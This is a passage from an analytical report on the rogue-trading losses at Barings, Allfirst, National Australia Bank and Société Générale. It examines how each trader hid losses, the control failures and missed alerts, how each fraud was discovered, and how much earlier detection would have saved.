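
| Bet | Stake | Total lost if this bet also fails | Chance of losing every bet so far |
|---|---|---|---|
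| 1 | £1m | £1m | 50% |
| 2 | £2m | £3m | 25% |
| 3 | £4m | £7m | 12.5% |
| 4 | £8m | £15m | 6.3% |
| 5 | £16m | £31m | 3.1% |
| 6 | £32m | £63m | 1.6% |
| 7 | £64m | £127m | 0.8% |
| 8 | £128m | £255m | 0.4% |

Suppose a trader bets £1 million at even odds and doubles his stake after each loss until he wins. Seven times out of eight, he wins within three bets and is never more than £3 million down. If he loses the first seven bets, he has to risk £128 million on the eighth to finish £1 million ahead. After *n* losses in a row he has lost 2ⁿ − 1 times his first stake. Barings' capital of £350 million would have covered eight losses but not a ninth, which would bring the total to £511 million.

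On average, the method makes him nothing. If he can afford eight bets, he has 255 chances in 256 of making £1 million and one chance in 256 of losing £255 million. Twice as much money would cover only one more bet, which would halve his chance of losing everything but roughly double the amount he could lose.

If the trader keeps going, the chance of at least one ruin is 32 per cent over 100 such sequences and passes 50 per cent at the 178th. Until he is ruined, every sequence ends in a profit. Brown and Steenbeek point out that a doubler's record therefore looks like skill until the disaster happens, and that his employer may give him more money because of it. At Barings, the false prices also made Leeson look skilled. Managers acknowledged at one point that his supposed arbitrage brought in over 60 per cent of the revenue from the group's derivatives business worldwide.

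In futures, the trader raises the stake by buying more contracts as the price falls. Suppose he buys 1,000 Nikkei contracts at 20,000, when each is worth ¥500 per index point, and doubles his holding after every fall of 200 points. By 19,400 he holds 8,000 contracts at an average price of 19,575 and has lost ¥700 million. A rebound of 175 points, less than 1 per cent, would recover the loss, but another fall of 200 points would increase it to ¥1.5 billion.

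He would probably run out of cash before he lost the will to continue. At the Singapore exchange's deposit of ¥625,000 a contract, he would need ¥625 million to open the first position. Once the index had fallen only 3 per cent, to 19,400, he would need ¥5 billion for deposits and ¥700 million to cover losses, about nine times the initial amount.

### Whether Leeson doubled

Leeson wrote in his memoir that he was increasingly sure "my doubling up and doubling up would pay off". He described a £6 million loss that turned into a profit when the market soared in July 1993, but he had to use the account again the following Monday.

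Brown and Steenbeek first tested this against market data by looking at total trading in Nikkei futures on the Singapore exchange, reasoning that a trader as large as Leeson who doubled would push up volume on the day after a loss but not after a gain. Leeson lost when shares fell and when Japanese government bonds rose, so they measured each day's gain or loss by the return on Nikkei futures minus the return on bond futures.

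Brown and Steenbeek found no significant link between this measure and the next day's trading volume from July to October 1994. From November 1994 until the bankruptcy, a fall of one percentage point in the measure went with about 4,400 more contracts traded the next day, roughly 17 per cent above the base level. Rises had no significant effect. Doubling would produce this pattern, but the relationship accounts for only 9 per cent of the daily variation in volume, and the data do not identify who was trading. After Leeson left, volume still rose after falls, by a little more than half as much. Brown and Steenbeek attribute this to the sale of his positions in a falling market. If the sale was over within weeks, that can't be the whole explanation, because their data run to the end of June 1995.

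They found no sign of doubling in bond futures, which Leeson also traded heavily. In November 1994 his account made up 24 per cent of the Singapore exchange's volume in these futures, and he ended up with more than 28,000 contracts sold. If he had been doubling there too, it would probably have shown.

The other test used Leeson's own positions from 26 January 1995 until he fled. He held more as his losses grew, a relationship significant at the 1 per cent level, and he sold only when he was ahead, and only modestly. This is much better evidence because it uses his own trades, not the whole market's. But it covers only four weeks, and a larger position also loses more in a falling market, so some of the correlation would have appeared even if he had been buying for other reasons.

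The evidence supports the view that Leeson doubled his bets in Nikkei futures in his last few months, but doubling poorly describes the whole period of concealment. A trader who strictly doubles soon either recovers his losses or runs out of money, whereas Leeson carried a loss from October 1993 to February 1995 without doing either. For much of that time his main unauthorised business was selling options, which he increased sharply from January 1994. He mostly sold straddles, a call and a put at the same exercise price. The seller of a straddle keeps the premiums if the index stays near that price and loses heavily if it moves far in either direction. Like doubling, this usually produces frequent small gains and an occasional very large loss, but the seller doesn't need to raise his stake.

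### The last eight weeks

Leeson lost three-quarters of the £827 million in the last 58 days, about 6 per cent of the time the account had existed. He lost an average of £10.7 million a day in that period, compared with £0.5 million a day in 1994.

Leeson entered 1995 badly exposed to any large move in the Nikkei. *Not Just One Man* reports that he had sold 70,892 Nikkei options, 34,400 of them in November and December 1994. At the end of December his options showed a gain of about $178 million. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January, the Nikkei fell, and by the end of February the options showed a loss of about $108 million. That change of $286 million, or about £180 million, was less than a third of what he lost in 1995.

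Most of the remaining losses came from futures. Leeson bought the Nikkei futures after the Kobe earthquake, and by 22 February he held 60,000 or more contracts with a face value of about ¥546 billion (roughly £3.5 billion), ten times the bank's capital. Each 1 per cent fall in the index cost Barings about £35 million. He held 49 per cent of the open Nikkei contracts for March delivery on the Singapore exchange, so he could not have sold quickly without driving the price down further.

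Leeson lost most of the money in his last two weeks, when the share, bond and options markets all moved against him, so the earthquake alone did not ruin Barings. In early February, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, he had at one point won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. He lost a quarter of the eventual total on a single day. That was over £200 million, about as much as he had lost in the two and a half years to the end of 1994.

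The start of his large-position phase is therefore hard to date. Exposure is the better guide, and his options sales and requests for dollars both grew sharply in early 1994. Measured from then, the phase lasted nearly fourteen months of the two years and seven months he went undetected. Counting only the Nikkei futures he bought after the earthquake would shorten it to about five weeks. The hidden loss exceeded the bank's capital for only about the last two weeks.

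Brown and Steenbeek cite the Singapore inspectors' estimate that stopping Leeson at the end of January would have limited the loss to about a quarter of the eventual figure, a loss Barings could probably have absorbed. According to a passage of the British inquiry's report that Lord Eatwell read to the House of Lords (Hansard 1995), the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, raised a query about Barings' position on 27 January, nearly four weeks before Leeson stopped trading.

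The loss kept growing after he fled. On 27 February, Clarke told the Commons that it had passed £600 million by the end of the previous week and that the bank faced "further unquantifiable losses", The Independent's *Barings dealer's £1m boast* reported. The final figure was unknown because the positions were still open. The inquiry's figure for the loss on 27 February is £827 million.

The true close-out loss was probably higher than the £100 million added after that date, because Leeson had already been gone for four days. If Clarke's first figure was complete, up to £227 million of the £827 million arose after Leeson fled, and the close-out loss was as much as £327 million. But Barings had had only a few days to reconstruct the account, so Clarke's figure may have been too low. Even if the close-out loss was £327 million, Leeson had already lost about two-thirds of the final £927 million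 when he left Singapore.

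## Allfirst and National Australia Bank, 1997–2004

John Rusnak traded currencies for Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). He began hiding losses in about 1997, and had lost $691.2 million by the time his colleagues caught him in February 2002. In January 2004 National Australia Bank (NAB), then the largest bank in Australia, found that four traders on its currency options desk had lost A$360 million, or about US$277 million. The four had made false entries since 2001, but almost all of the loss arose in the last four and a half months.

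### Rusnak's losses

AIB asked Eugene Ludwig, a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks, to investigate. His team's findings are in Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), which the press called the Ludwig report. The team had 30 days and no power to compel witnesses, and Rusnak refused to talk to it.

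The start date is the least certain part of the record. The team concluded only that the fraud "may have begun" around 1997, when Rusnak lost heavily on yen he had bought for future delivery. If it began that year, it went undetected for between four years and one month and five years and one month, depending on the month it started.

Allfirst (2002) published the loss for each year when it restated its accounts. Ludwig's team explained how Rusnak had hidden the total loss at each date from the end of 1999. All figures are in millions of dollars.

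| Date | Lost since previous date | Hidden loss | Fictitious assets | Unrecorded debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | 29.1 | 29.1 | | |
| End of 1998 | 12.4 | 41.5 | | |
| End of 1999 | 48.2 | 89.8 | 89.8 | nil |
| End of 2000 | 211.0 | 300.8 | 300.8 | nil |
| End of 2001 | 373.3 | 674.0 | 293.2 | 380.8 |
| 8 February 2002 | 17.2 | 691.2 | 291.6 | 397.3 |

(The last row also includes $2.3 million of genuine trading losses from 2002.)

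Rusnak's losses accelerated in 2000, when he lost more than twice as much as in the previous three years together. Of the final total, 87 per cent came after 1999. His superior had told him to stop trading if he lost $200,000 in a month. In 2001 he lost an average of $31 million a month, about 155 times that limit.

His bonus was 30 per cent of any trading profit above five times his salary. For 2001 he was due $220,456, so his recorded profit for the year must have been about $1.3 million. Allfirst was going to pay him on 8 February 2002, four days after it discovered the fraud.

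### Where the money came from

Rusnak found a way to pay once a month, whereas Leeson had to pay the Singapore clearing house every day. From 1999 he made most of his losing trades under agreements with Bank of America and Citibank that developed into prime brokerage accounts. A prime broker settles a client's trades with other dealers in its own name, then settles the combined result with the client. Most prime brokers demand collateral every day as prices move. Allfirst's prime brokers asked for none between monthly settlement dates, so Rusnak could lose money for weeks before Allfirst had to pay anything.

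The accounts also kept his individual trades out of Allfirst's records. Its back office was supposed to confirm only each day's net result, and didn't always do so. His large-position phase began in 1999 if dated from when these accounts let him trade on a larger scale, or at the start of 2000 if dated from the jump in losses. It lasted between two and three years.

Allfirst still had to pay at each settlement. Until early 2001 it paid from its own funds, and Rusnak covered the gap in the accounts with options he had never bought, recorded as valuable assets. But these assets also made his trading appear to tie up more and more of the bank's money. In 2000 Allfirst's treasurer, David Cronin, ordered that the cost of that money be charged against trading results. Recorded revenue from currency trading had risen from $6.6 million to $13.6 million, but total trading income rose by only about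 $1.1 million after the cost of funds. Robert Ray, Rusnak's direct superior, told him to use less of the bank's money.

In February 2001, Rusnak began in effect to borrow from other banks by selling them year-long options that were already worth a great deal, such as the right to sell yen at far above the market price. The buyer of such an option pays nearly its full value at the start and expects to get the money back when it expires, so the sale works like a loan. Rusnak sold five of them for a total of $300 million, and told one bank that "we need to outsource our balance sheet funding". He then recorded false repurchases, which removed the debts from Allfirst's books.

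By the end of 2001 he depended heavily on these sales. His fictitious assets had stopped growing at around $300 million, and his unrecorded debts exceeded his losses for the year. The debts were about $81 million more than the $300 million he had raised from the sales, probably because the options were themselves bets on the yen and lost money.

Allfirst's *Form 10-Q* (2002), a quarterly report to the American securities regulator, gives a fraud loss of $41.8 million for the first three months of 2001. That is about $14 million a month, slightly less than the average for 2000. Over the other nine months of 2001, Rusnak lost $331.5 million, or about $37 million a month. The timing supports the view of Ludwig's team that the option sales let him keep trading, though he might have found cash elsewhere.

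### Six days at Allfirst

In early December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two option trades on an employee's desk without confirmations, the documents in which the other party agrees that a trade exists. The employee said they needed none because the trades offset each other and the counterparties were in Asia. The supervisor pointed out that the options expired on different dates, so the trades did not offset each other. The supervisor says he ordered the employee to confirm them and all similar trades, but the employee says he was only asked to look into it. The employee did not confirm them, and the supervisor assumed he had.

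Cronin became suspicious separately in mid-January. He had ordered Rusnak to reduce the bank's money tied up in currency trading to below $150 million by the year end. The amount fell as ordered, then jumped to well over $200 million in one day. Cronin also learned that Rusnak's desk had traded $25 billion in December. By Cronin's account, he asked Ray what it would cost to close all of Rusnak's positions, and Ray eventually estimated $500,000 to do it at once or $300,000 to do it over a few weeks. The hidden loss was then more than $670 million.

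The concealment collapsed over the next three weeks:

- **Monday 28 January:** Cronin told a staff meeting that the bank was closing Rusnak's positions. Ray said that he expected Rusnak to quit.
- **Wednesday 30 January:** The back-office supervisor, who had heard the news, asked whether Rusnak was still trading. He found two more options without confirmations, and a search produced 12 in all. That night the employee telephoned the Asian banks. They either had no record of the options or did not trade such options at all.
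- **Thursday 31 January:** The most senior back-office manager told Rusnak about the problem. Rusnak promised to get the confirmations by the next morning.
- **Friday 1 February:** The employee found 12 written confirmations on his desk, and the back office thought they looked false. Rusnak threatened to resign and walked out for ten minutes. Ray agreed that the documents looked odd, but warned that losing Rusnak's profits would force job cuts in the back office.
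- **Sunday 3 February:** Rusnak promised to ring at nine in the evening with a broker's telephone number and never did. Three members of the back office stayed until one or two in the morning trying to reach him and the Asian banks.
- **Monday 4 February:** Rusnak did not come to work. Ray and the back-office manager told Cronin, who drove with Ray to Rusnak's house and failed to find him. Cronin then told Allfirst's senior managers, and they told AIB.

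AIB announced the fraud on 6 February, two days after it was discovered, and first estimated the loss at $750 million. Allfirst had closed or hedged every position by 8 February and later reduced the estimate to $691.2 million. Only $17.2 million of that arose in 2002, so closing the positions cost far less than it did at Barings. The Irish Echo reported that a court sentenced Rusnak to seven and a half years in prison and that AIB agreed to sell Allfirst to M&T, an American bank.

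Before Ludwig's team reported, Allfirst officials told the press that Rusnak's demands for more cash had prompted a treasury official to go back over his trades, according to The Irish Times' *Comfortable US family bank image shattered*. This is compatible with the longer account, in which his need for money drew Cronin's attention, and Cronin's decision to close the positions led the back office to look at the confirmations again.

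### The four traders at NAB

NAB hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate its losses, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the country's bank regulator, held a separate inquiry. Both reported in March 2004. The traders, Luke Duffy, Gianni Gray, David Bullen and Vince Ficarra, had recorded some real trades wrongly, entered false ones and valued positions at incorrect rates, according to Finance Train's *Case Study*, a summary of PwC's report.

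PwC dated the concealment from September 2001, according to *NAB traders exploited loopholes* (The Irish Times). Business Standard (2004) gives the amounts by which the traders had overstated their results at each 30 September, the end of NAB's financial year. *Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses* (Skeers, 2004) adds a figure for October 2003.

| Date | Hidden loss |
|---|---|
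| End of September 2001 | A$4m |
| End of September 2002 | about A$8m |
| October 2002 | nil |
| End of August 2003 | A$5.5m |
| End of September 2003 | A$42m |
| October 2003 | A$92m |
| 12 January 2004 | A$185m |
| After revaluation, 27 January 2004 | A$360m |

The month of the October 2003 figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from Skeers, who wrote for the World Socialist Web Site and was more interested in the bank's politics than its accounts. If the figure belongs to November or December, the loss grew more slowly in the autumn and faster around the new year. Skeers also reports irregularities from at least 2000, which would put the first false entry before September 2001.

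How long the NAB traders went undetected depends on the starting date. The Irish Times reported "up to three months", which roughly matches the period when the losses were large. Measured from September 2001, the lag was about two years and four months. The hidden loss had disappeared by October 2002, presumably because the desk had earned enough to cover it, but the traders built up a new one before the end of August 2003. A search for a hidden loss in October 2002 would have found nothing, as would one at Société Générale at the end of 2007.

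In September 2003, the last month of the financial year, the desk lost and hid A$35 million. It reported a profit of A$37 million for the year, but false entries were hiding a loss of A$42 million at the year end, so it had really lost about A$5 million. PwC found that the traders were hiding losses and protecting their bonuses, according to the Irish Examiner's *"Weakness in control procedures at NAB" says PWC*.

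After that the desk greatly increased its exposure to the US dollar, which fell by about ten cents against the Australian dollar. The traders hid the losses with more false entries, and NAB's finance chief, Richard McKinnon, said the vast majority of these were made between October 2003 and mid-January 2004, according to *NAB scandal highlights op risks in trading, yet again*. The hidden loss more than quadrupled in the 104 days to 12 January. The period of large positions lasted about four months, from September 2003.

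NAB first announced a loss of A$180 million on 13 January, a figure that came from removing the false trades. *NAB finds A$185m in losses from foreign currency options trading* reported a warning from the bank's chief executive, Frank Cicutto, that revaluing the remaining positions would probably add to the loss. The revaluation added A$175 million, roughly doubling the total. Some of this may have been a close-out loss from price changes after discovery, but the traders had also been valuing positions at wrong rates, so much of it had probably existed on 12 January.

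Catherine Walter, a NAB director, wrote to the board on 3 March 2004 that the bank could not present PwC's report as independent. The Parliament of Australia later published her letter. PwC's chief executive replied that APRA's separate inquiry had confirmed the firm's findings, according to East & Partners' *PwC boss lays down the law to Walters* (2004). Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since NAB had paid PwC and had replaced Walter as head of its audit committee after the report. The dispute affects who was to blame more than it affects the dates and amounts.

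### What ended each concealment

A colleague exposed the concealed losses at NAB. Singh's *How to Lose Millions in Speculative Currency Trading* (2004) credits a fellow trader in the Melbourne office, while The Irish Times reports that junior staff alerted management. Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture* also credits junior employees but dates their warning to late January, which can't be right because NAB announced the losses on 13 January. East & Partners' *Heads roll at NAB as PwC reveals litany of errors* (2004) reports that John Stewart, who became chief executive after the scandal, acknowledged that whistleblowers had uncovered the losses.

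The bank already had other evidence. APRA had raised concerns about risk management with NAB's board in January 2003, a year before the discovery, according to Financial Standard's *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004). The four traders routinely broke their risk limits, and Skeers counts 800 breaches. APRA found that line managers had failed to act on warnings from the bank's own risk system, according to *NAB releases Apra report*. The colleague's information probably mattered because false trades are harder to explain away than breached limits, which might have an innocent explanation.

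No colleague reported Rusnak. Another currency trader sat next to him, shared his terminal and sometimes passed on messages about his trades, but denied knowing of anything improper. Back-office staff did complain about Rusnak in 1999, mostly about his bullying and the difficulty of confirming his trades. The head of the back office collected their e-mails and gave them to Cronin, who called a meeting and asked everyone to be respectful. Back-office staff came to believe that managers sided with the traders because the traders made the money.

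The number of people involved may partly explain the difference. Rusnak worked alone, while the NAB scheme depended on four people keeping quiet in an office where others could see what they were doing. But two cases can't establish this, and at NAB the colleague spoke up only when the loss was already very large.

Allfirst could have uncovered the fraud in a single night at any point after 1997 by making the kind of calls it made on 30 January 2002. Rusnak at first forged confirmations, but from September 1998 he mostly stopped, because he had persuaded the employee responsible not to ask for them. Nobody at Allfirst made such calls for more than three years. Daiwa made this kind of direct check only after Iguchi had confessed. The two-week break that American regulators encourage did not expose Rusnak either, because Allfirst let him trade from his computer while he was away.

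### What earlier discovery would have saved

Allfirst's loss on dates between the published figures can be estimated by assuming that Rusnak lost money at a steady rate. The estimates are rough, especially for 1999, because he won some money back late that year and his total loss in the spring may have been larger than estimated.

In April 1999 the back office told Cronin about irregular settlements and missing confirmations. He had Rusnak briefly barred from the prime brokerage accounts, and Ray promised that he and Rusnak's supervisor would review every trade. Ludwig's team found no evidence that they did. The hidden loss was then around $55 million, 8 per cent of its final size.

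In March 2000 Citibank asked AIB whether Allfirst could cover a monthly settlement of more than $1 billion. AIB asked for a "discreet" inquiry and was satisfied when it learned, correctly, that Citibank owed Allfirst even more. Nobody asked why a small trading desk had such large positions. An investigation then would have found a loss of about $135 million and prevented about $555 million in further losses.

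Internal auditors came closer to finding the fraud in August 2000. They checked 25 transactions, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on Allfirst's books were false. According to Ludwig's team, a sample of two options would have had a 75 per cent chance of including a false one, and a sample of five more than 95 per cent. The loss was then about $220 million, so checking four more options would very probably have prevented about $470 million in further losses.

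Another check failed because of an even smaller expense. In July 2000 a risk analyst discovered that the exchange rates Allfirst used to value Rusnak's positions passed through his computer. A colleague told her that the bank would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. The following spring she found that Rusnak's spreadsheet was corrupt. He had altered the rates, but nobody investigated that possibility.

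In May 2001 a market source told AIB that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily. AIB's chief executive, Michael Buckley, called Cronin, who said average turnover was $159 million a day. Turnover in the following period was at least three or four times that. "I believed the matter was closed and did not follow it further," Buckley said later, according to The Irish Times' *Signs of Allfirst fraud were there in abundance but nobody noticed*. The loss in May 2001 was about $410 million, and discovering it then would have saved some $280 million. Even in early December 2001, confirming the two trades on the employee's desk would have saved about $50 million.

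The NAB estimates need one more assumption, because the figures before January 2004 include only the losses that the traders' false entries hid. The revaluation raised the total from A$185 million to A$360 million, so the table scales up the earlier figures in the same proportion. On 12 October 2003, a quarter before discovery, the false entries hid between A$42 million and A$92 million. In January 2003 they probably hid no more than A$5.5 million, the amount they hid that August.

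| Discovery | Allfirst's loss | Loss avoided | NAB's loss | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual date | $691m | | A$360m | |
| One quarter earlier | about $605m | 12% | A$82m–179m | 50–77% |
| One year earlier | about $317m | 54% | A$11m or less | at least 97% |

NAB lost more than Allfirst in the last three months before discovery, although its total loss was only 40 per cent as large. At the exchange rate of the time, finding the NAB traders three months sooner would have saved between US$139 million and US$214 million, while finding Rusnak three months sooner would have saved about US$86 million. An annual audit could have limited the damage at Allfirst, where the loss took years to build up. At NAB, an audit in August 2003 would have found A$5.5 million missing, and the next one, a year later, would have come far too late.

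## Société Générale, 2005–2008

Jérôme Kerviel's hidden position at Société Générale grew to roughly ten times the Nikkei position that ruined Barings, but on most dates it carried no large loss. He joined the bank in August 2000 as a middle-office employee and later became a junior trader, according to the Cour de cassation (2021), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. His job was to trade turbo warrants, which are options that become worthless if the underlying share or index reaches a set price, and to hedge the ones the bank sold to clients. His desk had a market risk limit of €125 million. On 18 January 2008 he held €49 billion of index futures, 392 times that limit and more than one and a half times the bank's equity of €31 billion.

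### Positions and results by date

The positions below come from the May 2008 report by Société Générale's inspectors. The results for 2005 and 2006 come from the inspectors' interim findings, which the bank attached to its *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* in February 2008.

| Date | Hidden position | Cumulative hidden result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | about €10m, in shares | €0.2m profit by year end |
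| August 2006 | about €140m, mostly in shares | €2m profit by year end |
| 24 January 2007 | €850m, short | |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6bn, short | |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6bn, short | close to nil |
| 30 June 2007 | €28bn, short | |
| 19 July 2007 | over €30bn, short | |
| 31 October 2007 | €30bn, short | |
| 31 December 2007 | no index futures | €1.5bn profit |
| 18 January 2008 | €49bn, long | |
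| 23 January 2008 | no index futures | €4.9bn loss |

Kerviel's first sizeable hidden bet was on shares in Allianz, a German insurer. In July 2005 his manager noticed an uncovered overnight position of about €10 million and reprimanded him informally, but missed the false trades Kerviel was starting to use. In 2006 Kerviel built a position of €100 million to €150 million in SolarWorld, a German solar company. A loss on either position could have embarrassed the bank, but neither was large enough to threaten it.

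Futures allowed him to trade on a larger scale. In 2006 he began taking hidden positions in futures on the DAX, the main index of German shares. His exposure grew 33-fold between 24 January and 30 June 2007. The bank covered most of the deposits required for the futures with bonds it already owned, so the growth used little cash at first.

Kerviel's position produced very little profit or loss at first. In his main portfolio, DAX futures lost €15.3 million in January 2007, made €42.4 million in February and lost €29.9 million in March. The net loss for the quarter was €2.8 million, or 0.05 per cent of the position he held at the end of March.

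He had probably already hidden one very large loss by the summer of 2007. From early June to late July, his main group of accounts needed about €1 billion of cash on average, as a short position would if prices were rising. In June the bank's accountants also found gaps of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between its books and those of a subsidiary, and the trades behind them resembled the ones he used to hide his results. Neither the cash balances nor the gaps measure the loss directly, and the inspectors warn that the balances mix many kinds of payment. If the bank had discovered him in June, it would probably have faced a loss of a billion euros or more and would still have had €28 billion of futures to buy back.

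Kerviel recovered his losses, and in August he was making false entries to offset gains of up to €343 million. In November he was offsetting gains of up to €528 million. He closed most of his first short position in August, built a second one from September, and closed that between 7 November and the end of the year.

Kerviel's final loss came from a new bet in the opposite direction to his earlier ones. He started buying index futures on 2 January 2008 and built a €49 billion position in 13 trading days, an average of €3.8 billion a day. Unlike Leeson, who had kept buying to recover an old loss, Kerviel had made a profit on his earlier positions. After two and a half years, he also had a good idea of which false trades his colleagues would accept. His exposure could therefore grow over years, while the final loss arose in three weeks.

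### The desk without a manager

Kerviel's direct manager resigned on 11 January 2007 and left on 26 January. The bank did not replace him until April, and the manager one level up made no interim arrangements. For two and a half months, the desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly results without really checking them. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main accounts.

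Kerviel began taking large positions in early 2007. His short position was almost seven times the desk's limit on 24 January and 45 times the limit by the end of March. Counted from 24 January, this phase lasted four days short of a year, though he held few index futures in August 2007 and none at the turn of the year.

The timing strongly suggests that the vacancy in his manager's post gave Kerviel his opportunity, but it can't explain the whole build-up. The old manager had already missed Kerviel's false trades in 2005 and 2006, and about four-fifths of the €30 billion position he held in July 2007 dated from after the new manager arrived.

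The new manager had no trading experience. He checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, and it did, because the false trades cancelled out the real ones. He did not regularly consult the database of each day's trades or the tool that explained where profits and losses came from. The inspectors believed that he could have detected the fraud with either one.

### Why he hid a profit

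By 31 December 2007 Kerviel had a hidden profit of €1,487 million and had officially reported a profit of €43 million for the year. He could not have declared the hidden profit without explaining how he had earned it.

His only authorised trading for the bank's own account was arbitrage on turbo warrants issued by competitors. He and a colleague had traded €916 million of these in the second half of the year and made about €5.5 million, or 0.6 per cent. At that margin, a profit of €1.5 billion would have required about €250 billion of trades. Such a profit would have shown anyone who saw it that he had taken enormous unauthorised risks, just as a loss would have.

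Kerviel declared a small part of his hidden profit. His official earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, and €25 million of the 2007 figure supposedly came from trading for the bank's own account. The inspectors could trace only about €3 million of that €25 million to the arbitrage. They also found that he had used €39 million of the hidden profit mainly to cover a €36 million loss on other bets. The bank gave him a bonus of €300,000 for 2007, half what he had asked for but five times his 2006 bonus.

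The concealed profit showed up in Kerviel's main accounts as a cash surplus of €1.3 billion from 28 December to 1 January, and his manager received those balances every morning. On 31 December Kerviel's trading assistant sent him an e-mail with a valuation of €1,464,129,513 in the subject line, within 2 per cent of the inspectors' reconstruction. The inspectors concluded that the assistant must have known about the false trades to arrive at that number, but left it to the courts to decide whether he had colluded.

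### How the bank found him

Kerviel's attempt to hide the profit exposed him. At the end of December he was offsetting it with eight false forward contracts (private agreements similar to futures) with a subsidiary of the bank. On 2 January he asked the back office to replace the subsidiary with an outside broker. That broker had no agreement to post collateral, so the bank's risk systems treated the contracts as a very large unsecured credit.

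The alert appeared in the risk department's daily report on Monday 7 January, and staff suspected an error because the amount was so large. The next day an employee who supported the traders asked Kerviel about it, but she later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the contracts on 9 January, and the risk department considered the matter closed the following day.

The bank's accountants, however, were calculating its capital requirement from data that still included the contracts. On 15 January they found that the eight trades had added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which the requirement is based. One accountant wrote that the trades were making the capital ratio "explode". At a meeting on 17 January, Kerviel said the other party to the trades was really a different bank, which reduced the increase to about €390 million.

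On Friday 18 January, a front-office manager thought it odd that the contracts were so large and that the other party was a broker. He went to see Kerviel, who at 12.59 sent him a forged e-mail from the supposed counterparty. That evening a group of managers decided to telephone the other bank on Saturday. The call showed that the trade did not exist, and by Sunday 20 January Société Générale had found the whole €49 billion.

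As at Allfirst, a call to the supposed counterparty revealed that the trades were fake. If Kerviel bought at an even pace, he held about €15 billion of futures when the risk department saw the first alert, so a call that evening would have stopped him from buying the other €34 billion. At the same rate of loss, the €15 billion position would have lost about €2 billion, and his hidden profit would have covered most of it.

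The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades from June 2006 onwards, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. In April 2007 accounting staff found an unexplained difference of €95 million, and in July a colleague noticed a trade with a face value of €7 billion and a fictitious counterparty. The people who raised the alerts mostly followed their procedures, which did not require them to verify his explanations or to tell their superiors. When they asked Kerviel about a trade, he corrected or cancelled it, and the anomaly disappeared.

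Eurex, the German futures exchange, also noticed Kerviel's trading and wrote to the bank twice in November 2007. It asked, among other things, about his purchase of 6,000 DAX contracts, worth almost €1.2 billion, in two hours. The bank's compliance staff replied with Kerviel's explanations, and his direct manager did not react. Fimat, the Société Générale subsidiary that acted as his broker, started its own inquiry that month because one of its desks was earning so much from his orders. Its investigators suggested contacting the parent bank, but Fimat's management thought it was too early.

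### The sale and the close-out loss

Société Générale sold the futures from Monday 21 to Wednesday 23 January, at an average of more than €16 billion a day. It lost €6.4 billion, or 13 per cent of the position's face value.

The inspectors' single figure does not show how much of that loss existed by 18 January. Kerviel still had his €1.5 billion profit from 2007 to offset it. If the position had lost less than 3 per cent by that date, he had no cumulative hidden loss when the bank discovered him, and the entire net €4.9 billion was a close-out loss. The table shows the result under three hypothetical assumptions.

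| Loss on the position by 18 January | Loss before the sale | Close-out loss | Cumulative hidden result at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | €1.0bn | €5.4bn | €0.5bn profit |
| 5 per cent | €2.5bn | €4.0bn | €1.0bn loss |
| 8 per cent | €3.9bn | €2.5bn | €2.4bn loss |

Some commentators put much of the blame on the sale. Kikar HaShabbat's *פרשיית קרוויאל*, an article on an Israeli news site, describes a hurried sale while markets were falling sharply. The article is a weak source for details, but a 13 per cent loss within three weeks means that prices fell steeply. It is unclear how far the bank's own selling pushed them down. Selling €49 billion of futures in three days would depress most markets, and a slower sale might have fetched a better average price.

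A slower sale might also have fetched a worse price. Each further fall of 1 per cent would have cost the bank another €490 million, and a fall of 10 per cent would have cost nearly a sixth of its equity. Keeping the futures would have meant continuing Kerviel's bet with full knowledge of its size. The decision to sell quickly therefore seems reasonable, even if it turned out to be expensive, but that doesn't settle how much of the loss Kerviel should answer for.

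The total loss is better established than its split between losses before the sale and losses during it. The inspectors confirmed the figures that the trading division had calculated during the sale, and the board had PwC review the inspectors' work. All of them worked for the bank or were paid by it. Kerviel asked the appeal court in Versailles to appoint an expert, and the court refused. Société Générale (2016) took the refusal as confirmation of the €4.9 billion net loss. The courts have used the figure of €4,915,610,154, which does not distinguish between the two periods.

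### What his superiors knew

Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing. The inspectors found that nobody above him knew the size of the overnight positions or how he hid them. If his superiors did know, the detection lag would be shorter. For example, if the new manager understood the scheme when he arrived in April 2007, it would be about 22 months instead of two years and seven months, and the hidden loss at that point would have been close to nil.

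The most detailed case against the bank comes from a working paper that an accountant, Cédric Bourgeois, wrote for French prosecutors in May 2008. *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair* reports that somebody later shredded the paper and that it was pieced back together. Bourgeois thought it "barely plausible" that Kerviel's direct manager knew nothing after so many alerts in 2007. He also quoted the head of surveillance at Eurex, who told investigators that the bank knew its trader's positions because it had paid the margin calls.

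According to the paper, Kerviel bought more than a million Euro Stoxx contracts and 150,000 DAX contracts on 19 October 2007 alone, and the bank paid €2 billion in margin calls at the end of the day. These numbers seem doubtful. Eurex's letter implies a price of about €200,000 per DAX contract, so 150,000 of them were worth €30 billion. Buying them would have closed his entire short position, but the inspectors found that he was still €30 billion short on 31 October. The figures may be running totals mistaken for one day's trading.

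Even so, the bank had the means to see that it was paying out very large sums because of one trader. From April 2007 his trading accounted for about a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division owed its broker in Frankfurt, and in early November for up to 60 per cent. The broker's daily statement listed the amounts by account. According to the inspectors, the back office paid the total and checked that it matched the bank's own calculation, but nobody was assigned to check individual accounts. The cost of his deposits appeared in a monthly spreadsheet, which went only to a manager five levels above him.

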